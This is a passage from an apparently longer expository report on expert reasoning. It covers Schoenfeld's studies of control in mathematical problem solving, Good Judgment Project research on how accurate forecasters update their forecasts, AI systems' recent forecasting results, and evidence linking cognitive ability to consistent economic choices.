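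Beliefs affect how long people keep trying. *Learning to think mathematically* (Schoenfeld, 1992) reports a survey of twelve high school mathematics classes. On average, students thought a typical homework problem should take 2.2 minutes, and that 11.7 minutes was long enough to know a problem was impossible. This matched their experience, since one of their tests allowed about two minutes per question. Students who believe this may give up on problems they could have solved. So people can err either by abandoning a problem too early or by sticking with one approach for too long.

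### Two timelines

Schoenfeld divided each recording into *episodes*, periods in which people work on one large task. He sorted the episodes into six types:

- reading or rereading the problem
- analysing it in a coherent, structured way
- exploring it in a much less structured way
- planning all or part of a solution
- carrying out the plan
- checking the solution

He then drew a timeline of each attempt, showing which activity people were engaged in at each minute.

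In one session, two students had to find which three points on a circle form the triangle with the largest area and justify their answer. They guessed correctly that the triangle should be equilateral, then started to calculate its area and were still calculating twenty minutes later. When Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help, they couldn't explain.

Whatever the result, calculating the area of one triangle would not have helped the students, because it doesn't show that all the others are smaller. A short argument shows that no triangle with unequal sides can be the largest. If two sides are unequal, the corner where they meet can be moved along the circle until they match, while the third side stays fixed. This makes the triangle taller and so increases its area.

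Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60 per cent of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose a direction, and kept to it regardless of how it was going. He called these attempts "wild goose chases".

The contrasting timeline shows a university mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. He spent more than half his time trying to understand the problem, and he often commented on how his solution was going. He had fewer of the necessary facts at hand than most of the students who tried the same problem, and he also thought of plenty of unpromising approaches. But he solved the problem, unlike the vast majority of the students.

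### Dividing a triangle

The mathematician first had to show that, for any triangle, a ruler and compass are enough to construct a line parallel to the base that halves the area. The mathematician then had to determine whether lines constructed the same way could divide the triangle into five equal areas.

A line parallel to a triangle's base cuts off a smaller triangle of the same shape at the top. If the smaller triangle's height is *r* times the original height, its area is *r*² times the original area, so halving the area requires *r* = 1/√2. The mathematician worked this out and began looking for a way to construct 1/√2. He then noticed that it equals √2/2, which is easier to construct. A square whose side is the original triangle's height has a diagonal √2 times that height, so he only had to halve the diagonal.

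For the second part he needed four lines, which cut off the top one, two, three and four fifths of the area. The transcript shows him going through several ideas:

1. He saw that repeated halving gives any power of two, and wondered whether similar reasoning would work for five. Halving never produces five equal parts, and he soon moved on.
2. He noticed that cutting off one fifth would require constructing √5. He seems to have hoped that this was impossible, which would have answered the question with a no. But √5 can be constructed, so he found no contradiction and gave up this line.
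3. He put √5 to use instead. It gave him the line for one fifth, and the method from the first part then gave him two fifths and four fifths. Only three fifths remained, for which *r* is √3/√5, or √15/5. Dividing a length by five is easy, so everything now depended on √15.
4. He wrote √15 as √(16 − 1), said he didn't like it, and left it.
5. He tried to remember the algebra that determines which lengths can be constructed. He had last taught that course five years earlier and couldn't recall it, so he decided to try something else.
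6. He drew a right-angled triangle with one side of length 1 and a longest side of length 4. By Pythagoras's theorem, the remaining side is √(16 − 1), or √15, so the answer was yes.

The mathematician's fourth idea was right, but he had rejected it because it didn't look promising. This mistake did little harm because he also gave up quickly on the algebra and still had time to return to 16 − 1 from another direction. He controlled his search partly by not spending long on any mistake. His success makes this easier to admire, however. If he had run out of time after the fifth idea, his transcript might have looked like that of someone who couldn't settle on an approach.

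### Can students learn control?

In Schoenfeld's university course on problem solving, students spent about a third of the time working in small groups. As he walked around the room, he would ask them what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help them. At first they usually had no answer. To avoid being caught unprepared, they began discussing the questions before he arrived, and by the end of the term this had become a habit.

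In a recording made after the course, one pair of students began with an approach that rested on an unfounded assumption, and dropped it after a few minutes. Their second approach led to eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation before they decided to start again and soon found a solution. In Schoenfeld's view, success on such problems depends a good deal on luck and prior knowledge, and control gave the pair the chance to reach the right approach.

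They tried three approaches, whereas the students working on the triangle in the circle had tried one. In Gobet's chess experiment, however, masters considered fewer first moves than class A players. The number of ideas people try is therefore a poor measure of how well they use their effort. The time they spend on a bad idea before dropping it is a better one.

After the course, fewer than 20 per cent of attempts were wild goose chases, and students solved more problems. But Schoenfeld does not say how many attempts this figure is based on, and he reports no comparison group. The earlier figure of 60 per cent comes from a collection that included high school students, so the two figures may describe different kinds of people. The course also taught strategies and gave students a term of practice, either of which could have improved their results without changing how they controlled their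 search. Schoenfeld later called the course an "existence proof" that the right kind of teaching can make students better at solving problems, which fairly describes what such evidence can support.

*Process Regulation in the Problem-Solving Processes of Fifth Graders* (Rott, 2013) summarizes a 1997 trial by Mevarech and Kramarski that did have a control group. Three classes of seventh graders trained in monitoring and regulating their own work did significantly better on mathematics tests than five classes without the training. This is better evidence that such training helps, although with only eight classes, differences between teachers could explain some of the gap. Test results also don't show whether the students improved because they dropped bad approaches sooner.

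Lester, Garofalo and Kroll also taught self-monitoring to two seventh-grade classes, for about 16 hours over 12 weeks. They concluded that control develops alongside an understanding of the mathematics, and that students learn it best within a particular subject. Teachers found it hard to keep using the method when students struggled with the basic material. If control depends on knowing the subject, it may be less of a general skill than Schoenfeld's three questions suggest.

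Rott looked for wild goose chases among children aged 10 to 12, who worked on problems in pairs at a university in Hanover. He counted an attempt as one if it consisted only of exploring, or only of exploring and analysing.

| Type of attempt | Attempts | Mostly or fully solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild goose chase | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| Other | 56 | 40 | 71% |

The difference is large, but poor control may not explain all of it. Most of the other attempts included some planning or checking, and a child who never has a promising idea has nothing to plan or check. Some attempts may therefore have counted as wild goose chases because they were failing. Rott also graded each child separately even though partners worked together, so the 88 results are not fully independent.

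Control is also difficult to code. Raters in Rott's team agreed fairly well on where episodes began and what type they were, but with Schoenfeld's descriptions they could not reliably identify the moments when children assessed their own progress, so they had to adopt a different system. These moments are central to Schoenfeld's explanation of why the mathematician succeeded.

### Are all mathematicians good at this?

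Schoenfeld's timeline shows only one mathematician. Selden and Selden describe research in which Thomas DeFranco tested whether mathematicians in general work this way. In his pilot study of eight mathematicians with doctorates, many did not solve the problems or show the self-monitoring that Schoenfeld had attributed to experts.

DeFranco compared eight mathematicians of national or international reputation with eight less recognized mathematicians who had doctorates and had published research. Each worked on four problems with no time limit. One was to prove that if a side of a triangle is shorter than the average of the other two sides, then the angle opposite it is smaller than the average of the other two angles. The eminent group solved 29 of their 32 problems, and the other group solved 7.

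The less eminent mathematicians mostly avoided persisting with bad approaches, but in 17 of their 32 attempts they failed to make good use of what they knew. Members of both groups sometimes forgot a useful fact, such as the law of cosines, but this held back only the less eminent group. So solvers need to find a better approach as well as give up bad ones. DeFranco judged that the eminent group made better control decisions in 22 attempts. This judgement is hard to make independently of the result, because a detour tends to look sensible once it has led to a solution. The groups may also have differed in general ability or in how much they enjoyed such puzzles.

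Recognizing the type of problem does not seem to explain mathematicians' success on unfamiliar problems either. In a 1981 study by Chi and colleagues, physics students grouped textbook problems by the objects involved, such as pulleys, while advanced graduate students grouped them by principles such as conservation of energy. But McGivney-Burelle (1999), in *The nature of control in the problem-solving process*, found that mathematicians with doctorates misidentified the underlying structure of complex problems in about half of their attempts. Those who identified it correctly were not significantly more likely to solve the problem or to control their work efficiently. The study was small, though, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

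Carlson and Bloom (2005) observed 12 mathematicians working on four tasks. The mathematicians imagined an approach, played it out in their heads, and accepted or rejected it before carrying it out. They chose well partly because they had a lot of well-connected knowledge, and partly because they could manage their frustration. This suggests that experts reject many bad ideas before writing anything down, so even a careful transcript may undercount the ideas they considered. Savic later applied the same framework to writing proofs in *On Similarities and Differences between Proving and Problem Solving*, but focused on only two people.

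Insights may also arrive in ways that people do not control. Scientific American describes a study that recorded six mathematicians at chalkboards and found a period of instability before they had an insight. If insights do arrive this way, what looks like a decision to change direction may sometimes be an early sign of a new idea.

Schoenfeld has acknowledged that the people he studied worked in a laboratory, with little time, on problems he had chosen. Research mathematicians often choose their own problems, change them as they go, and work on them for months or years. Dropping an idea after five minutes may be wise in a twenty-minute session, but it could be a serious mistake in research, where a good approach may take weeks to show results.

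Recent work has made larger samples possible. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. 640 participants thought aloud and 60 worked silently for comparison, and the recordings yielded 4,947 usable attempts. However, an arithmetic puzzle gives people much less room to go wrong than a geometry proof does, and no study of practising mathematicians has come close to this size. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) applies Schoenfeld's episodes to AI models, which can also persist with a bad approach.

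## What do the most accurate forecasters do with information?

The most accurate forecasters of world events return to their forecasts often and usually change them only a little. Weaker forecasters tend to repeat their first forecast or make rare, large changes. The best forecasters also seem to gather more information than others, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that chess masters consider fewer first moves than weaker players. Most of the evidence comes from a single tournament.

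### The tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a contest in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the contest. They recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them for probabilities on nearly 500 questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Volunteers could change their forecasts until a question closed.

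The researchers graded forecasts with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores 2.

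The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 75 per cent chance expects a score of 0.375 from reporting 75 per cent, and a worse score of 0.42 from reporting 90 per cent. The researchers scored each day's forecast separately and averaged the results, so volunteers scored better if they were right early.

At the end of each season, the most accurate 2 per cent became *superforecasters* and could work together in small teams the following season. About 70 per cent kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65. These figures would be much lower if success were mostly luck.

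### Ability, open-mindedness and effort

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 volunteers over the first two seasons. It leaves out the superforecasters, who worked under different conditions, but including them did not change the results. In the table, a positive correlation means people who scored higher on the measure were more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
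|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Score on abstract pattern puzzles | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (second-year test) | 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

The pattern puzzles are a standard test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The correlation between puzzle scores and forecasting accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have made up for some differences in ability.

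On the open-mindedness questionnaire, the volunteers rated how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views. Their average was 5.9 out of 7, which left little room for differences among them. Two related questionnaires, including one on how much people dislike leaving a question unsettled, did not significantly predict accuracy.

Measures of effort predicted accuracy better than ability or open-mindedness did. The evidence on how much information people sought is less direct. Superforecasters were more likely than other groups to share relevant news and question their teammates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, but their teammates were also likely to reply with something useful.

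### Small and frequent changes

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used over 400,000 forecasts from all four seasons to examine how people change their minds in *Small steps to accuracy*. Their main analysis covers 515 volunteers who worked alone. The researchers measured how often each volunteer made a new forecast, how large the changes were, and how often the volunteer actively re-entered the same forecast. They measured these habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that a few lucky questions could not create a link between the two.

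The average untrained volunteer had a Brier score of 0.36. The table shows the predicted scores for people one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the others.

| Habit | Low value | Predicted score | High value | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change, in percentage points | 10 | 0.33 | 31 | 0.39 |
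| Forecasts that repeat the previous one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The differences are larger when the habits occur together. Volunteers who made small, frequent changes had an average score of 0.29, while those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.43, close to the score for always saying 50 per cent. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the main sample.

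Forecasters who update often and those who make small updates seem to have separate advantages. Frequent updaters logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. Their first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last ones were much better. People who made small updates read no more news than others, but they had higher fluid intelligence. Their first forecasts were already more accurate, so they had less to correct.

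Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30 per cent smaller or larger. Smaller changes made scores up to 4 per cent worse, while changes 20 to 30 per cent larger improved scores by about 0.3 per cent, so the analysis doesn't support deliberately making smaller changes.

### When small steps are right

Bayes's theorem, which was applied to diagnosis in the section on medicine, shows how much a forecast should change in response to new information. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 30 per cent chance of falling this year, which is odds of 3 to 7. A minor party then leaves the coalition. If such a departure is 1.5 times as likely when a government is going to fall as when it isn't, the new odds are 3/7 × 1.5, or about 0.64 to 1, and the forecast should rise to 39 per cent. A second independent piece of news of the same strength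 should raise it to 49 per cent, and a third to 59 per cent.

Steps of about ten points are right here only because each piece of news is weak and independent of the others. If the prime minister resigned, and a resignation were 20 times as likely when a government is about to fall as when it is not, the forecast should jump from 30 to 90 per cent at once. If three newspapers report the same party's departure, that is only one piece of evidence, so the forecast should rise only from 30 to 39 per cent.

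A forecaster who looks at the question only after all three pieces of news have arrived should go straight from 30 to 59 per cent. A large change may therefore be the correct response to a long absence, but the absence still worsens the forecaster's score. Suppose the question is open for 40 days, the news arrives on days 10, 20 and 30, and the government falls. A forecaster who updates each time scores 0.64, while one who waits until day 30 scores 0.82, even though both finish at 59 per cent. Frequent updating is therefore linked to accuracy partly because every day's forecast is scored.

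Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where news usually comes in large pieces, as in professional sport or clinical drug trials. The findings don't depend on the status quo holding, since the same patterns appeared in questions where it changed.

### One hour of training

The project also ran randomized experiments, which can show what makes people more accurate in a way that comparisons between volunteers can't. It randomly assigned about half the volunteers to roughly an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, combine conflicting sources, and revise their forecasts as news came in. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov gives the example of two polls that show different candidates ahead. Most people believe the poll they like, but averaging the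 two works better.

Training improved accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent in each season. Trained volunteers made 12 per cent smaller changes to their forecasts, although nobody had told them to. They also updated 15 per cent more often, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.075).

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that making smaller changes to forecasts accounts for 29 per cent of the benefit of training, with a margin of error from 9 to 55 per cent. This estimate is less certain than the effect of training, because they randomized the training but not the size of the changes. Training may have improved people's first forecasts, and better first forecasts would have needed smaller changes later.

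### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting accuracy into three parts and illustrates them with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25 per cent.

- A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 50 per cent after heads and 0 after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects *information*.
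- A forecaster who sees a toss of some unrelated coin, and takes it for the first toss, also says 50 or 0 per cent. This variation has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is *noise*.
- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time says 36 per cent without seeing any toss. This error always goes in the same direction, so it is *bias*.

For real questions, the model represents everything that makes an event more or less likely as a single hidden number, *Z*, with a variance of 1. The event happens if *Z* is above zero. Each forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, *X*, and the three parts are:

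bias = average of *X* − average of *Z*

information = covariance of *X* and *Z*

noise = variance of *X* − covariance of *X* and *Z*

Covariance measures how much two numbers rise and fall together. An information value of 1 would mean knowing the future. Nobody can observe *X* or *Z*, so Satopää and colleagues estimate the three parts from many people's forecasts on many questions. The table compares forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known.

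| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | About a third |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | About a sixth |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | About half |

The positive bias means that untrained volunteers expected too much change. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.16 and the untrained volunteers 0.38 (Satopää and colleagues report half these values because they count only one of the two squared differences). Training improved individuals' accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers meant it to reduce bias.

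Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters succeed more by limiting random error, or noise, than by reading the news with unusual insight. Gathering information could still matter, because superforecasters had nearly twice as much of it as untrained volunteers, and consulting more sources can reduce noise as independent errors partly cancel out. The model counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, whatever its cause. Superforecasters also worked in teams where they could see one another's forecasts, which may have made them less erratic too.

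In the last ten days before the outcome, superforecasters became more biased than trained volunteers in ordinary teams. Some seem to have forecast 0 per cent when the event could still happen in the remaining week. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to finish first. Lowering a forecast from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent usually improves the score a little and occasionally worsens it a lot, which makes sense for someone who cares mainly about winning. If so, the superforecasters were not maximizing accuracy, as the researchers wanted them to.

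### Why do the best forecasters gather more?

The most obvious difference from chess is that the evidence keeps changing. A chess position stays the same while a player thinks, but half of the forecasting questions were open for more than 81 days, so forecasters could update on facts that did not exist when they made their last forecast. When Mellers and colleagues analysed only people's first forecasts, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared, as we would expect if updating helps by bringing in new facts. However, people who spent longer on a question before forecasting were more accurate even on their first forecasts, so new facts can't fully explain why some people were more accurate than others.

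Forecasters may also have few patterns to recognize. IARPA chose unrelated subjects, from bond yields to Arctic sea ice, to minimize the advantage of specialist knowledge. Forecasters can look up how often similar events have happened, but this is a slow substitute for a chess master's memory of similar positions. According to AI Impacts, forecasts for which trained volunteers reported doing this had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next best technique (lower is better). But questions with obvious precedents may be easier. A better test would be whether specialists gather less information on questions within their own field than outside it.

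Using volunteers probably makes effort look more important than it is. Participants received $150 or $250 a season for answering at least 25 questions, however accurate they were, so they could largely choose how much work to do. Their ability also varied less than the general population's, because they all had to have a degree or be about to finish one, and almost two thirds of those Mellers and colleagues studied had some postgraduate training. For both reasons, effort would predict accuracy better relative to ability than it would among employees of mixed ability who all had to work equally hard.

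Effort alone does not explain the results either. People who made small changes to their forecasts were more accurate without reading more news, and people who attempted more questions were no more accurate. Re-entering the same forecast takes some effort, yet people who did it more often were less accurate. The link between updating often and accuracy was no longer significant among superforecasters, who already updated often. Among other volunteers, accuracy may partly cause frequent updating, because people who do well may enjoy the contest and put more effort into it.

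The best forecasters therefore resemble strong chess players in starting with better answers. But they also have to follow a changing world, which takes repeated work even when the first answer was good. There is less evidence that they spend this effort where it is most useful. Tetlock advises people to skip questions that are easy or hopelessly unpredictable, but these studies mostly counted each person's visits and clicks and did not test whether forecasters focused on the questions where their effort would help most.

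### AI forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had answered different questions in 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for the difficulty of the questions.

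In a more direct comparison on the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

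The leading AI forecasting systems are mostly general-purpose models with added software for finding and combining information. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Metaculus estimated that such additions were worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialized systems by November.

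Some of the benefit of more information may come from copying market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the AI systems are given the market price. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price. Copying can't explain the results on questions generated from economic and other data, where 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in July. Forecasters can do well on these questions by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something happens, which AI systems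 can do quickly.

Combining AI systems' forecasts can reduce noise, as it does with people's forecasts, but adding more forecasters doesn't always help. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the team of ten.

It is less clear whether AI systems forecast better when they reason for longer. *Foresight Arena* and other works attribute gains in accuracy to larger models, information retrieval and combining forecasts, and the leading systems use all three.

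## Are people of higher cognitive ability closer to maximizing expected utility?

People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability come closer to maximizing expected utility, but the link is usually modest, and even top scorers often depart from the theory. Their advantage seems to come from making fewer mistakes and considering more sides of a choice, rather than from calculating expected values, which hardly anyone does. Most of this evidence concerns small choices about money, which require no special expertise.

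### Choices that contradict each other

To judge whether people maximize expected utility, researchers need to know what those people want. Someone who turns down a gamble may be making a mistake or just dislike risk. Economists can avoid this problem by checking whether a person's choices contradict one another. They call this approach *revealed preference* because it infers what people prefer from what they choose.

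Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bread rolls, and always wants more of both. On Monday apples cost €1 and rolls €2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 rolls. On Tuesday apples cost €2 and rolls €1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 rolls. She spends €10 each day.

On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for €8, so Monday's choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's choice implies that she prefers Tuesday's. Unless her tastes changed overnight, no ranking of the two baskets fits both choices. If she had bought each basket on the other day, she would have had the same food for €16 instead of €20.

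The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how serious such contradictions are. Economists shrink all the budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the fraction of each budget that remains. If the shopper's budget is cut to 80 per cent of what she spent, or €8 a day, the other basket is no longer cheaper than her budget, and she may like the two baskets equally. Her index is therefore 0.8, which means her inconsistency wasted about 20 per cent of her money. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

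Contradictions can also involve a longer chain of preferences, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices contain no contradictions of any length, those choices maximize some utility function.

### Consistency among Dutch adults

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, calculated this index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, knowing that only one account would count and that each was equally likely. The terms changed every round. In one round, a participant might be able to put 100 points in blue, 50 in red, or a mix. Blue and red points correspond to the shopper's apples and rolls.

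The average index was 0.88. About 23 per cent of participants never contradicted themselves, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95. When Choi and colleagues simulated people who chose at random, the average was only 0.66, so most participants were not choosing at random.

After adjusting for other characteristics, Choi and colleagues found that the most educated participants scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the least educated. Those with the highest household incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with the lowest, people under 35 scored about 5 points higher than those aged 65 or over, and men scored 2.4 points higher than women. But scores varied far more within these groups than between them, and all these characteristics, together with occupation and family situation, accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

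Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth if the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index, even after adjusting for income, education and age. The link hardly changed when they also adjusted for past income, attitudes to risk, and conscientiousness. Part of the explanation may be that more consistent people were more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law strongly favours. However, researchers can't randomly assign consistency, so some unmeasured trait could still make people both consistent and wealthy.

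Education is only a rough guide to cognitive ability. The *cognitive reflection test*, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, is a more direct measure. It has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Scores on this test are related to scores on longer tests of general ability.

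Among the 467 participants who took the reflection test, the correlation between scores and consistency was 0.19, so scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in consistency. Participants who took longer over their choices were, if anything, slightly less consistent, with a correlation of −0.075.

### Consistent but not sensible

A person can score 1 on this index and still choose badly. For example, someone who puts every point in the red account in every round never makes contradictory choices, because those choices maximize red points. But when the limits are 100 points in blue and 50 in red, this person gets an even chance of 50 points instead of an even chance of 100. Twenty-nine participants almost always chose the same end of the line.

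To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues used the fact that the two accounts were equally likely to count, so anyone who cares only about money should regard 20 blue points and 40 red ones as equally good as 40 blue and 20 red. They added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. Its average fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

Consistency doesn't require much thought, either. Someone who always puts the same number of points in each account will score 1, and an extremely risk-averse person should do exactly that. The index can't distinguish that person from someone who divides the points equally to avoid thinking. It therefore measures whether people act as though they had a goal, but not whether they are pursuing any particular goal or searching hard for the best way to reach it. Tests of whether AI models have consistent preferences have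 the same limitation.

### Patience and small gambles

Very small stakes allow a stricter test because expected-utility theory then gives a nearly definite answer. Winning or losing 40 cents makes no real difference to most people's finances, so they have little reason to value the last cent less than the first. People who maximize expected utility should therefore take whichever gamble pays more on average.

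Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012), in *Who is “Behavioral”?*, offered choices between sums of money to 173 final-year pupils at a school in Santiago, Chile. Most had been at the school since they were four or five, so differences in schooling can't explain much of the result. In some questions, the pupils could take 250 pesos (about 40 US cents) or an even chance of a larger sum. In others, they could take 500 pesos immediately or a different sum a week later. Refusing to wait for 550 pesos means turning down a return of 10 per cent a week, which, compounded over a year, would multiply an investment about 140 times.

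Only 7.5 per cent of the pupils chose the higher average payoff in every gamble, and 25 per cent were patient every time. Pupils whose maths scores were one standard deviation higher were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the higher average payoff in every gamble, and about 9 points more likely to be patient every time.

The pupils knew enough arithmetic to do better. In the second year of the study, Benjamin and colleagues also asked 81 of them to compare 250 with half of each larger sum, which is the calculation the gambles require, and only five made any mistakes. Yet only a third took the higher average payoff every time they chose between a sure payment and a gamble. The abler pupils may have been more likely to do the calculation without being told to, or to notice that it was relevant.

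In a small follow-up with younger pupils, Benjamin and colleagues asked participants to write down a reason for each choice. Twenty of them had already answered the questions about waiting earlier in the session, without distraction. These twenty made an average of 4.25 patient choices out of 6 the first time and 5.05 when they had to give reasons. Practice may explain some of the increase, because the pupils were seeing the questions for the second time.

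Maths scores were not clearly related to how much money pupils gave to an anonymous schoolmate. This comparison is useful because neither keeping the money nor sharing it is a mistake. Pupils with higher scores seem to have been better at getting money, but there is no sign that they were more selfish.

High ability doesn't eliminate these departures from the theory. Benjamin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with Harvard undergraduates. Among those with a perfect score on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, only 36 per cent consistently took the better gamble and 67 per cent were always patient.

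Broader tests show a stronger relationship. Researchers gave 331 people several tests of intelligence and several of rational thinking, and estimated that the underlying abilities correlate at 0.54, which means they share about 29 per cent of their variation. This correlation is higher than the 0.19 among Dutch adults partly because combining several tests reduces the effect of chance errors on any one of them. Some of the rationality tests had little in common with the others, so there may be no single skill of choosing rationally. The ability to control attention accounted for part of the link between intelligence and rationality.

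### Mistakes that look like caution

If abler people pay closer attention, they may simply make fewer careless mistakes, which complicates research on whether they are more willing to take risks. In *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, Lilleholt (2019) combined 97 studies of gambles in which people could only gain, with more than 90,000 participants, and found that people with higher ability were slightly less averse to risk. He found no such link in 41 studies of gambles with both gains and losses, or in 12 studies of losses alone.

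*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Tyran and colleagues, 2013) shows how careless mistakes could produce a link between cognitive ability and measured risk aversion even if ability had no effect on people's attitudes to risk. Researchers often measure these attitudes with a list of ten choices between a fairly safe gamble and a riskier one. The riskier gamble improves from one choice to the next, so people should start with the safe option and switch at some point. The more safe choices they make, the more risk-averse they appear.

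Suppose that Ann and Beth are both slightly averse to risk, and that their true preferences call for three safe choices out of ten. Ann makes no mistakes. Beth loses concentration on 40 per cent of the rows and picks at random. If a person should make *k* safe choices and picks at random on a share *e* of the rows, the expected number of safe choices is:

*k* + *e*(5 − *k*)

Beth therefore makes 3 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.8, safe choices on average and looks more cautious than Ann. Suppose a second list has different gambles, and the same preferences would lead to seven safe choices. Beth then makes 7 − 0.4 × 2, or 6.2, on average and looks bolder than Ann, because her mistakes move her average towards five on either list. If Ann also has the higher test score, researchers who use only the first list will conclude that ability makes people bolder, while those who use only the second will conclude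 that it makes them more cautious.

Andersson and colleagues found this pattern when they gave two such lists to a large sample of Danish adults. The correlation between ability and the number of safe choices was −0.085 on the first list and +0.129 on the second. The same reversal appeared among the 793 people who completed both lists and passed the attention checks. When they combined the lists and allowed for different error rates, Andersson and colleagues found no relationship between ability and attitudes to risk, although abler people made fewer errors.

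Other studies mostly support this explanation. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 studies with 18,422 participants and found an overall correlation of −0.03 between ability and risk aversion, with a margin of error that includes zero. The average was −0.10 on tests where random answers look cautious, but 0.01 where they look bold and 0.02 where they look neutral. However, Lilleholt tested various study features and found none that affected the link consistently across gains, losses and mixed gambles.

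The Chilean results could have the same problem. A patient pupil should wait in five of the six choices, so a pupil who picks at random will look impatient. But in the first year of the study, 87 of the 92 pupils switched from the immediate payment to the later one at most once as the later payment grew, which rarely happens by chance. Only 70 switched at most once on the comparable gambles. Random mistakes are therefore a less likely explanation for the link with patience than for the link with risk.

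People who make fewer mistakes come closer to maximizing their own expected utility, whatever their attitude to risk. The objection is to the further claim that higher ability changes how much risk people want to take.

### What people think about when they choose

Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, studied how people of higher cognitive ability make better choices. They gave 80 American students 40 hypothetical choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble, such as $50 for sure or a 5 per cent chance of $4,000, which is worth $200 on average. Immediately after each choice, the students said aloud what they remembered thinking. They also took the cognitive reflection test and tests of working memory and *numeracy*, or how well people understand numbers and probabilities.

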